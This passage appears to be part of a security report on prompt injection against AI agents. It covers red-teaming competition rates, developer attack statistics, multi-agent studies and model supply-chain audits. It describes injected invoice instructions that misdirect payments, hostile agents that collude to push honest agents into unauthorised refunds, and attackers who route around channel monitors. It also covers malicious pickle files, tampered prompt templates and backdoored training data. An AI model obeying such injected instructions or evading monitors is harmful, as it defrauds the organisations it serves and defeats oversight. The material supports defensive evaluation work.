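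A persistent attacker could do better than the competition's rates suggest, because those rates average the work of experts and beginners and count every failed experiment. Such an attacker needs only one success, so the 13 of 37 scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed are more informative here than the 0.5% rate. Even 13 could be too low, because the number of successful attacks was still rising roughly in line with attempts when the competition ended, and a longer one might have broken more scenarios.

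The rates also exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user. The rules gave each attack only one turn, while an email attacker could send several messages that build on one another. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked leading closed models differently. Their report covers safety testing more broadly, but it is a reason not to choose an agent from single-turn rates alone.

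Uneven effort among attackers makes small differences between models hard to interpret. The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for around 88% of the activity. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised their order, and most models attracted 130–160 attackers. Even so, a few skilled people could change a model's attack success rate by concentrating on it. Uneven effort alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Opus still faced about 12,000 attempts.

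Ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem before answering, so security might differ for users who turn it on. Kimi K2 failed against 30% of replayed attacks with reasoning and 35% without it. Reasoning can't explain the overall ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with it and Opus 4.5 came first without it.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. By November, Reflection had also entered its Beam model in the IPI Black Challenge, a three-week bug bounty (a contest that pays people to report weaknesses). Participants attack agents in the software that customers use, which should better show how well complete products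 resist injection.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that arena attacks collected in these rounds succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming may be close to its limit. But the replayed attacks were not adapted to these models, so people with time to work on the newer models might still succeed.

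### Developers' own scores

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon with an adaptive automated attacker. Sixteen agents, also running on Gemini 4 Argon, worked together to find text that would make the target call an unrelated tool. They could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The target resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66 after the full search. If each attempt had kept the same chance of success, the attackers would have been expected to break about 26 scenarios by the end. They broke 34, which suggests that they were learning, although chance could explain part of the difference.

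The strength of the attacker mattered as much as the number of attempts. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model, ran the search, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through 150 attempts, so a developer that tested only with Flash could have reported a perfect score.

The unrelated actions in Google's test were mostly harmless, such as logging a health measurement. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to see whether the model would follow a stranger's instructions at all. A model might refuse more often if the action were plainly dangerous. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model, so the result doesn't measure the failure rate of a finished Google product.

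According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) shows that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after only eight attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, one more successful attack in a new scenario would have raised either rate by about seven points.

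In a coding environment, the same model had no failures in 200 attempts. Digital Applied (2026) reports a coding failure rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, both under adaptive attack with 200 attempts per scenario. Coding security may have worsened after Opus 4.6 and then partly recovered, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the differences.

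| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unrelated tool calls, 16 attacking agents | 150 per scenario | 13% of scenarios |
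| Gemini 4 Argon | Unrelated tool calls, 16 attacking agents | 320 per scenario | 34% of scenarios |

Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The record shows progress against that benchmark's attacks, but a buyer would still need the attack success rate and the number of attempts to estimate the remaining risk. The June results also predate Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card for these newer models has its own section on prompt injection, which their users should consult instead of the June figures.

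*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. OpenAI published the scores on 7 October. The meaning of the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injection depends on the attacker and on whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. If each independent attempt had a 2.87% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. GPT-6 Sol would be much harder to attack if 2.87% were instead the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded within 200 adaptive attempts.

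## Test scenarios with several agents

The fuzzers and competitions described so far mostly test one agent against an attacker. Companies also divide work among several agents, so that one reads the mail, another checks the records and a third makes payments. A second agent may stop an attack by noticing what the first one missed, but an attack can also spread from an agent that reads strangers' emails to one that can spend money.

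*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It defines such a system as two or more separately addressable agents that affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. The definition doesn't depend on the number of models, so five agents running on the same model count as five. An agent that plans, criticises and checks its own work internally counts as one.

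### What a builder must fix

One invented example is an accounts office with four agents. The mail agent reads invoices, the records agent compares them with orders, the approval agent releases payments and the payment agent sends the money. An attacker emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a real supplier's money into a different account. The builder has to make at least six decisions before anyone can test this.

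| Choice | In the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Who the agents are | Four agents with different jobs, all running on the same model |
| Who can message whom | Mail to records, records to approval, approval to payment |
| What memory they share | A supplier file that the records agent can change and the others can read |
| Who holds authority to act | Only the approval agent can release a payment, and only the payment agent can send it |
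| Where the attacker starts | Outside the company, able to send one email |
| Which harm counts | Money goes to an account that the supplier never gave |

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker. An external attacker controls material or services outside the system, and a user-level attacker works through an authorised user's interface. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the message router or the memory store. A test result for one position is weak evidence about the others. For example, an office that resists hostile emails may still fail if the attacker controls its records agent.

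The review also groups system-level harms into seven families:

- hostile influence spreads beyond the agent where it entered;
- agents that should give independent opinions stop being independent;
- a vote or other group decision is corrupt;
- the system drifts from its authorised goal;
- private information reaches an agent that should not have it;
- an instruction or permission has effects beyond its original purpose;
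- one agent's behaviour makes the service unavailable to others.

The misdirected payment belongs to the sixth family. Each handover looks valid because the approval agent is allowed to release payments and the payment agent is allowed to send them. Only someone who can trace the new account number back to a stranger's email can detect the fault. The builder therefore also has to decide whether messages include the source of their contents, and how much of the exchange a monitoring program can read.

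These choices tend to change together. Adding a supervisor to the office would add an agent, new message routes and perhaps a new source of authority, so any of these could explain a fall in successful attacks. Yang and colleagues recommend that testers change one choice at a time where possible, and otherwise report what else changed.

### Counting one attack in three ways

Suppose the harmful instruction survives each of the office's three handovers with probability 0.8. It then reaches the payment agent about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

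In 125 runs, the records agent would accept and pass on the instruction 100 times, the approval agent 80 times, and the payment agent would receive and accept it 64 times. Testers could report this as any of three success rates:

| What the testers count | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages carrying the instruction that the next agent accepted | 244 | 305 | 80% |
| Agents after the mail agent that accepted the instruction, over all runs | 244 | 375 | 65% |
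| Runs in which the instruction reached the payment agent | 64 | 125 | 51% |

If the payment agent then sends the money in half of those 64 runs, the company loses money in 32 of the 125 runs, or 26%. All four figures come from the same attack on the same system.

The choice of unit also affects how effective a repair appears. Halving the survival rate at any one handover halves the share of runs in which the instruction arrives, to about 26%. But the rate per message would fall to 57% if the developer repaired the first handover and only to 70% if they repaired the last, because an early repair also prevents later hostile messages from being sent. A developer who looked only at the rate per message would wrongly conclude that the early repair protected the money better.

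The 51% figure holds only if the three agents make independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they all run on the same model. In the extreme case, any text that gets past the first agent would also get past the other two, and the instruction would arrive in 80% of runs.

Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution was a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculated their own attack success rate, but they counted different events. Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit, as in "per-message" or "per-run" success rate, and measuring the intermediate stages when claiming that an attack spreads.

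### Whether the failure needs several agents

An attack on a multi-agent system might have worked just as well on one agent. To find out, testers could give a single agent all four jobs in the accounts office, with the same tools and the same hostile email. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can contribute to a failure:

- **Inherited:** the failure stays about the same without the interaction. If the single agent also misdirects the money in about 26% of runs, dividing the work made little difference.
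- **Interaction-amplified:** the failure can happen without the interaction, but the interaction changes how likely, widespread, lasting or damaging it is. This would be the case if the single agent misdirected the money in only 5% of runs.
- **Composition-induced:** the failure appears only when agents or steps combine. For example, two agents might each hold a harmless fragment of an instruction that becomes harmful when a third puts the fragments together.
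- **Structurally multi-agent:** the failure concerns something that exists only between agents. If two of three voting agents secretly coordinate, the vote is no longer independent, and a single agent has no vote to corrupt.

Interaction between agents can also make a system safer. If the single agent had misdirected the money in 60% of runs, the four-agent office would have prevented more than half of the losses.

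Comparing the office with a single agent is hard because the single agent would both read the attacker's email and have the power to pay, while the office separates these roles. A different result could come from combining the roles as well as from removing the messages between agents. For a structural failure, removing the other agents would remove what testers want to examine, so they have to keep the group and change one relation within it, such as which agents can see another's vote.

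Few evaluations make the necessary comparison. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 tested inherited or amplified effects, and only six of those compared the system with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a multi-agent system, but not that having several agents mattered. Thirty-six works, including some of the 21, tested effects with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation in question. Success rates from competitions against single agents can't supply the missing comparisons, because those agents had different tasks and tools.

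### One hostile agent in six existing systems

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used multi-agent systems, each with one hostile agent. One, MetaGPT, passes a programming job along a fixed line of specialist agents. In another, LLM Debate, agents propose answers and criticise one another's.

An attack enters in one of three places: the material an agent receives, the profile that defines its role, or a message on its way to another agent. The attacker tries to divert the system to another task, make it fail or get it to reveal confidential information. The 1,356 test cases combine 28 attacks with ordinary problems in mathematics, programming, science and medicine. The problems are complex enough for agents to divide among themselves, because one uncompromised agent might solve an easy problem alone and hide the attack's effect.

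The results below are for programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the attack diverted the system.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks diverted |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 51% | 100% |
| LLM Debate | 54% | 100% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 95% |
| AutoGen | 51% | 81% |
| AgentVerse | 58% | 48% |
| CAMEL | 14% | 20% |

CAMEL's low attack rate may only reflect its weakness at ordinary tasks. AgentVerse is better evidence that design can help, since it completed the most tasks and was diverted in fewer than half. An and colleagues credit agents that act as critics, which both AgentVerse and CAMEL have. But the six systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the critic's effect.

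In a smaller experiment, the team kept the message routes fixed and changed only the agents' roles. An attack that almost always succeeded with one set of roles mostly failed with another. Reproducing a scenario therefore requires knowing the agents' roles as well as who can message whom.

To measure spread, An and colleagues defined a Propagation Vulnerability Index. They place the hostile agent at each position in turn and record the attack success rate, ASRᵢ, and the number of steps from that position to the final answer, Lᵢ. The index is an average that gives more weight to distant positions:

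PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣLⱼ) × ASRᵢ

Suppose a system has three agents, one, two and three steps from the answer, and attacks from those positions succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The index is (1 × 60 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 10) / 6 = 25%, while the ordinary average is 33%. The index is lower because the attack weakens with distance. If the attack succeeded 60% of the time from every position, both figures would be 60%. A high index can therefore mean that distance weakens attacks little or that attacks often succeed from every position, and readers need the ordinary average to tell which.

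Testing all three kinds of goal also shows when a defence reduces one kind of attack but increases another. In another set of programming tests, repeating the user's task to MetaGPT's agents cut diversions from 79% to 10% but raised leaks of confidential information from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues suggest that the leak attacks were embedded in the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced them. Their own defence removes everything from an agent's state that the task doesn't need. It cut MetaGPT's diversions to zero and its leaks to 10%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 58% to 44%. In AgentVerse, attacks meant to make the task fail succeeded 74% of the time with this defence, up from 60%.

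The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small model Qwen2.5-7B, all far behind current models. It compared multi-agent systems only with one another, so it can't show how much of MetaGPT's 100% is inherited from the single agent.

### Separated duties in simulated organisations

Banks often prevent fraud by requiring one employee to check a transaction and another to carry it out. *MAStrike* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MABench, a testbed that applies this principle to agents. It simulates a bank's customer service, a software company's engineering department and a corporate sales department.

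In the bank, one group of agents verifies the customer's identity, transactions and recent activity. A second group assesses the customer's device, the account's history and the bank's policy. Both groups are supposed to clear a sensitive request before an agent in a third group acts on it. Each group has a coordinator, and an orchestrator at the top makes the final decision.

The separation also applies to the tools. For example, the engineering department's compliance officer can read email and job tickets but can't run commands. The tools imitate real products such as Salesforce and Slack, and every test runs in a new process with freshly loaded data.

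The harmless tests cover 34 workflows with 20 cases each, or 680 in total. The harmful tests cover ten kinds of forbidden action for each organisation, such as replacing a customer's card without authorisation. An attack succeeds only if the system carries out the action, which a judge confirms by checking the state of the simulated organisation.

The attacker knows the agents' roles, sees their messages and, in the main experiment, controls up to two of them. The attacker can't control the agent that holds the forbidden tool, so the attack has to pass through at least one honest agent. In one case, someone asked the sales department to refund $192,000 to a customer who had paid only $153,600. The two controlled agents vouched for the amount and the policy, and the honest payment agent issued the refund. In a case at the bank, an honest agent flagged suspicious activity, but the system still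 reset the customer's password. The bank case tests how the orchestrator treats one warning among several approvals, which a single-agent scenario can't test.

Attacks by Xu and colleagues succeeded in 61.8% of tests with Claude Opus 4.7, 55.6% with GPT-5.5 and 51.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over ten categories of harm. Four earlier methods succeeded in between 0% and 19.4% of tests. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers refined their attacks against Claude and then replayed them on the other two.

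The averages also hide large differences between the organisations. Attacks succeeded in 67% to 100% of tests across the engineering categories but only 2.5% to 35% in sales. The sales agents also completed none of their legitimate deal tasks with Claude or GPT-5.5 and only 2.5% with Gemini, yet attackers got them to approve unauthorised deals in 15–25% of tests. The low attack rates in sales are therefore weak evidence of security.

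Xu and colleagues designed the harmful tasks to require cooperation between controlled agents, and their attacks succeeded more often as the attacker controlled more of them. They also measured whether controlling two agents together had a larger effect than the sum of controlling each alone. Suppose an attack never succeeds without a controlled agent, succeeds 10% of the time with the first alone, 5% with the second alone and 60% with both. The combination then adds 60 − 10 − 5 = 45 percentage points. They found strong combined effects for some pairs and weak or negative ones for others, depending on the task. Testers who always use the same pair could therefore badly misjudge the system.

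The team also ran safety monitors developed at Salesforce on records of three attack scenarios in the sales department. Some monitors detected one combination of controlled agents twice as accurately as they detected another. Each step in these attacks could look reasonable to a monitor even though the sequence was harmful.

### Changing one channel at a time

Comparing whole systems does not show which connection an attack depended on. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) ran each task normally, then repeated it with altered messages on one channel, a one-way link between two agents. The altered messages contained relevant but false information, which later agents could ignore, correct or repeat. An attack succeeded if the system completed the task correctly in the normal run but not in the altered one.

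The researchers repeated this for every channel in eight layouts, including a chain, a ring and a mesh in which every agent can message every other. They used five open-weight models and three scenarios. In the customer service scenario, five agents decide on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each sees only the records its role requires. In the software engineering scenario, five specialists all see the same programming problem. In the debate scenario, identical agents discuss the same question.

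Averaged across channels, attacks on customer service succeeded about 35% of the time in the chain and 10% in the mesh. In the debates, the average was about 7% or less. The debaters could check a false message against the original question, but a customer-service supervisor had no other source for a fact that only the database agent could see. A test scenario that gives every agent all the information may therefore make a system look safer than one where records are divided among agents.

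Channels within the same layout also differed in impact. In customer service, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Part of this concentration could be luck, because the researchers ranked the channels by the same results they then added up, and the scenario had only 20 tasks.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis by ranking the channels without using any attack results. They based the ranking on each channel's position in the network and on how much ordinary accuracy fell when they removed the channel or blanked its messages. The top 10% of channels covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random and 39.6% for a ranking made with hindsight. The concentration is therefore predictable, and testers with little time could start with the highest-ranked channels.

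A channel may be hard to reach even if an attack on it would be damaging. Attacks on internal channels succeeded up to about 70% of the time in the ring, but an attacker would first have to take over an internal agent or intercept its messages. Attacks succeeded 5–18% of the time on channels that an outsider could influence through customer messages or database records. A company also needs to know how likely an attacker is to reach a channel, because a scenario that lets the attacker rewrite any message only measures the damage after that point.

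The team then used a program that detects unsupported claims to monitor the top-ranked fifth of channels. This prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 34.0% when the program monitored every channel, and interfered less with ordinary work. When the attacker knew which channels were monitored and used others, up to 97% of attacks succeeded.

### From an accepted message to actual harm

Agents from different companies can find one another and exchange work through shared protocols. *Agent-Canary-MAS* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tests three of them: Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). In these tests, the attacker is a legitimate participant with ordinary privileges and can change only what its role allows it to publish or send.

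The researchers wrote tasks in matched pairs, one harmful and one harmless. Both versions have the same goal, starting facts, roles, tools and message routes, and differ only in one property that the attacker controls. The team defined 13 types of deviation and adapted each to the three protocols. For each combination, they wrote five scenarios in each of five fields (healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel). This gives 13 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 975 pairs.

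In one finance scenario, a coordinator agent must check whether a batch of payments is approved. A hostile service publishes a misleading description of itself so that the coordinator queries it instead of the proper source. If the coordinator does, this step of the attack has succeeded, but the payment agent might still check the answer against the company's records and hold the batch, which would prevent any harm.

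Liu and colleagues therefore report two rates. Local success is the share of completed pairs in which the intended deviation happened. The consequence rate is the share of those local successes that changed the task's outcome. The table shows four of the 45 combinations of protocol, risk type and model.

| Protocol | What the attacker misuses | Model | Local success | Consequence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
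| ANP | Authority given to returned content | GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| ANP | Choice of recipient or route | GLM-5.2 | 66.7% | 100% |
| A2A | Authority given to returned content | GLM-5.2 | 99.9% | 91.7% |
| BCS | Choice of recipient or route | GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 100% |

With ANP and GLM-5.2, hostile content almost always got through but changed the outcome in about 7% of completed tasks (0.973 × 0.071). Misdirected messages got through less often but changed the outcome in about 67%. These figures are approximate because they multiply published rates that are averaged over subtypes and fields. Still, a team that ranked the two risks by how often they got through would fix the less harmful one first.

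This is probably because ANP checks who sent a message but not whether the sender has authority over the decision. Later agents often asked for more evidence before acting on such content, but they rarely noticed when a message had gone to the wrong recipient.

Comparing the harmful and harmless versions gives good evidence that the altered property caused the harm. It doesn't show that the harm required several agents, because both versions have the same number. The consequences are simulated decisions and records. Some depended on a judge running on the same model as the agents, so the judge and the agents could make the same mistake.

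Liu and colleagues also tested which records investigators need after an incident. An automated investigator using the protocols' own logs scored 29.7% at identifying the responsible agent, on a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. The score rose to 95.5% with records that linked the choice of an agent, the delivery of its message, the first use of that message and the final effect.

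A defence that checked an agent's authority at each handover cut local success on the finance tasks from 86.1% to 53.8% and the consequence rate from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of pairs that ran to completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%. The experiment did not measure the cost and delay added by the checks.

### Fixed teams and incomplete records

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, and 42 of them, including ACIArena and MESA, fixed which agents took part before the test began. The other two let agents create a limited number of new agents, all under one administrator. There is therefore little evidence about systems that agents run by strangers can join or leave. Agent-Canary-MAS partly addresses this gap by letting agents choose partners, but the builder still sets the pool of candidates in advance.

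A claim about how many hostile agents a group can tolerate may no longer hold if new agents can join. A classical result says that computers that must agree on a decision can tolerate faults only in fewer than a third of them. A group of seven could therefore tolerate two hostile members. If those two could create two more hostile agents, four of the group's nine members would be hostile, which is above the limit. A scenario for such a group needs to specify who can admit new agents and whether a new agent gets a vote.

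Many evaluations also omit details that another team would need. Yang and colleagues found that 38 of the 44 evaluations reported who could message whom and 32 identified the model, but only 18 gave the exact number of agents. Twenty recorded the full sequence of events, and only one of those also recorded which events depended on which. A log might show that the records agent read a hostile email and that the payment agent later sent money to the wrong account, without showing that the first event caused the second. Testers could check this by replaying the run with only the email removed.

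Recovery has been tested less than prevention. To test it in the accounts office, the builder would remove the attacker, clean up the supplier file as planned and then process a genuine invoice from the supplier whose account number the attacker changed.

### ATLAS techniques in these scenarios

Most of these attacks match ATLAS techniques for single agents. Hostile instructions in an email, a tool description or another agent's message come under LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). A false entry in the supplier file fits AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which has separate Memory and Thread sub-techniques. The hostile role profiles in ACIArena resemble Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE added in the same release as AI Agent Context Poisoning.

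If confidential information appears only in the system's final answer during an ACIArena test, the leak would not count as Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), because no tool sent the information anywhere.

None of the 16 tactics in MITRE's July 2026 data file is specifically about communication between agents. The closest is Lateral Movement, which covers gaining access to and control of other systems. MITRE's description lists agents, model registries, databases and training pipelines as places an attacker might move to next. The tactic is a poor fit for a payment agent that accepts a false message, because the attacker has neither logged in to the agent nor taken control of it.

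A finding from a multi-agent test therefore needs to include the instruction's route between agents, as well as the technique ID and ATLAS release. For the accounts office, it might read: "AML.T0051, ATLAS release 2026.07: an instruction in an outside email passed from the mail agent through the records and approval agents to the payment agent in 64 of 125 runs, and the payment agent sent money to the attacker's account in 32 runs."

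## Audits of models: files, origin, training data and behaviour

The tests described so far take the model inside the agent as given, but most builders did not train that model. They rent it from a developer such as OpenAI, or download one whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Suppose the builder of the email assistant downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned (trained further) for office work. The stranger could have hidden malicious code in the files or trained the model to misuse its tools, and neither attack would need a hostile email.

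In a supply-chain audit, auditors look for such problems before the model goes into use. They can check the model's files and their origin, its training data and its behaviour. Someone who rents a model can't open its files or read its training data, so much of this applies only to downloaded models. The agent's tools and the registries that distribute them need a separate audit.

The table matches each depth of audit to entries in MITRE's July 2026 data file.

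| Depth | ATLAS techniques and their grades | Relevant mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), realized; Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000), realized; Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), demonstrated | Vulnerability Scanning (AML.M0016); Restrict Library Loading (AML.M0011) |
| Origin | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003), realized; Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001), realized; AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), realized | Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014); Code Signing (AML.M0013); AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) |
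| Training data | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002), realized; Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), realized; Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000), demonstrated | Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007); Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) |
| Behaviour | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), demonstrated; Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001), demonstrated | Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) |

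MITRE grades the parent technique for altered models, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), as realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that grade. This may be because attackers rarely plant hidden behaviour in a model's weights, or because victims rarely notice it.

### Files

Some file formats store a model as a small program that rebuilds it. The most important is pickle, the standard way to save objects in the programming language Python. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, loading a pickle file runs a series of instructions that can call almost any Python function. These instructions normally just reconstruct the model, but a malicious file can also use them to steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer. On Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, researchers have found files that do both.

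Safer formats remove this risk by leaving out the instructions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, so the file cannot call a function. It has also passed independent security audits.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Repositories containing pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those came from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, so many users may have loaded the safer copy. But people who fine-tune a SafeTensors model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. The assistant's builder therefore has to check every file the software will load, including files without weights.

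Builders who must use pickle have two main defences. A scanner checks the file against a list of forbidden operations, while a restricted loader allows only operations on a permitted list. Kellas and colleagues tested their own loader, PickleBall, along with two scanners and the restricted loader in the PyTorch machine-learning library.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
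|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners missed some malicious models because no list of forbidden operations can be complete. The loaders missed none but blocked many harmless models, which gives people a reason to switch the loaders off. Some software libraries already disable PyTorch's loader so that their own models work. PickleBall blocks fewer harmless models because it first analyses each library's code to find which operations its models need.

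Even a modest false-alarm rate can make most warnings false when malicious files are rare. Suppose a company scans 100,000 models, of which 100 are malicious. At ModelScan's rates, it would catch about 89 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless ones, so only about 1.4% of its warnings would be correct. Clearing a false alarm can take considerable work. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless language-analysis model with more than a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and the library's source code to establish that it was safe.

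The false-alarm rates in the table may be higher than a typical company would see. In a survey of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's loader would reject, compared with 37.7% of models in the test. The two figures are not directly comparable because the survey counted repositories, but the test set probably also had a disproportionate number of unusual models.

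The loaders missed none of the 84 malicious models, but the true miss rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 3.5% at 95% confidence, and new kinds of attack might succeed more often. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested ten scanners and four model hubs and found that gaps remain, including in PyTorch's default restricted loader.

If the assistant's files pass these checks, loading them is unlikely to run an attacker's code. The builder still has to inspect the settings packaged with the weights. GGUF, a format designed for running language models efficiently, can include the template that assembles the model's context. According to MITRE, an attacker who alters this template can insert hidden instructions into every later request without changing the weights. The attack needs no software flaw, so a scanner that looks only for dangerous code may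 miss it. An auditor could compare the template with the original developer's copy.

### Origin

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file almost always produces a different hash, so the builder can compare the hash of the downloaded model with the one its publisher lists. If they match, the builder has the file the publisher described. But an attacker who takes over the publisher's page can replace both the model and its hash.

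A digital signature makes this substitution harder by tying the files to a key or account that only the publisher should control. One open standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Its members Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first full version of its signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The publisher uses it to list the model's files and their hashes, then sign the whole list. OpenSSF (2025) specifies that the signature goes in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

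According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the user's program then checks that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that nobody has altered the model since its publisher signed it. Provided nobody has stolen the publisher's key, a valid signature therefore proves who published the model and that it is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. If the stranger planted a backdoor in the office model before signing it, the signature would still be valid. An honest company could also unknowingly sign a dangerous model, for example if someone had poisoned the training data.

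Google (2025) recommends checking the signature when a model reaches a hub, when a developer selects it for an application and before anyone trains it further. Google says each user can then trust the model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Signatures work best against impersonation and tampering. In an experiment with Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, OpenSSF showed how signatures could help users distinguish a model published by Meta from one uploaded by a fake account. Signatures give less protection against a rug pull, in which a publisher attracts users with a good model and then releases a malicious update. Both versions would have valid signatures from the same publisher, so the assistant's builder would need to audit the update as if it were a new model.

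NVIDIA uses the standard to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer lists both NGC and Kaggle as adopters. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for organisations introducing signing. These examples don't show what share of public models are signed or how often users check the signatures.

A bill of materials lists what went into a system. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum contents of such a list for AI. According to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the list should cover models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and other dependencies. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with complete lists can quickly identify which of its systems are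 affected.

The AI guidance is voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the guidance will probably change as AI develops. The guidance supplements the general requirements for software, which the US agency CISA and its foreign partners updated in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide a software bill of materials. That obligation applies from December 2027.

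The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. The stranger could leave a poisoned dataset off the list, or include it without knowing it was poisoned. MITRE recommends signing these lists as well, but the signature would show who wrote the list, not whether it was complete.

Auditors may also come across ATLAS identifiers that predate AML.T0115. MITRE's D3FEND website still has pages for two of them, *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058) and *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019).

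### Training data

Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from public websites that strangers can edit. An attacker can add documents that teach a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Earlier researchers generally assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

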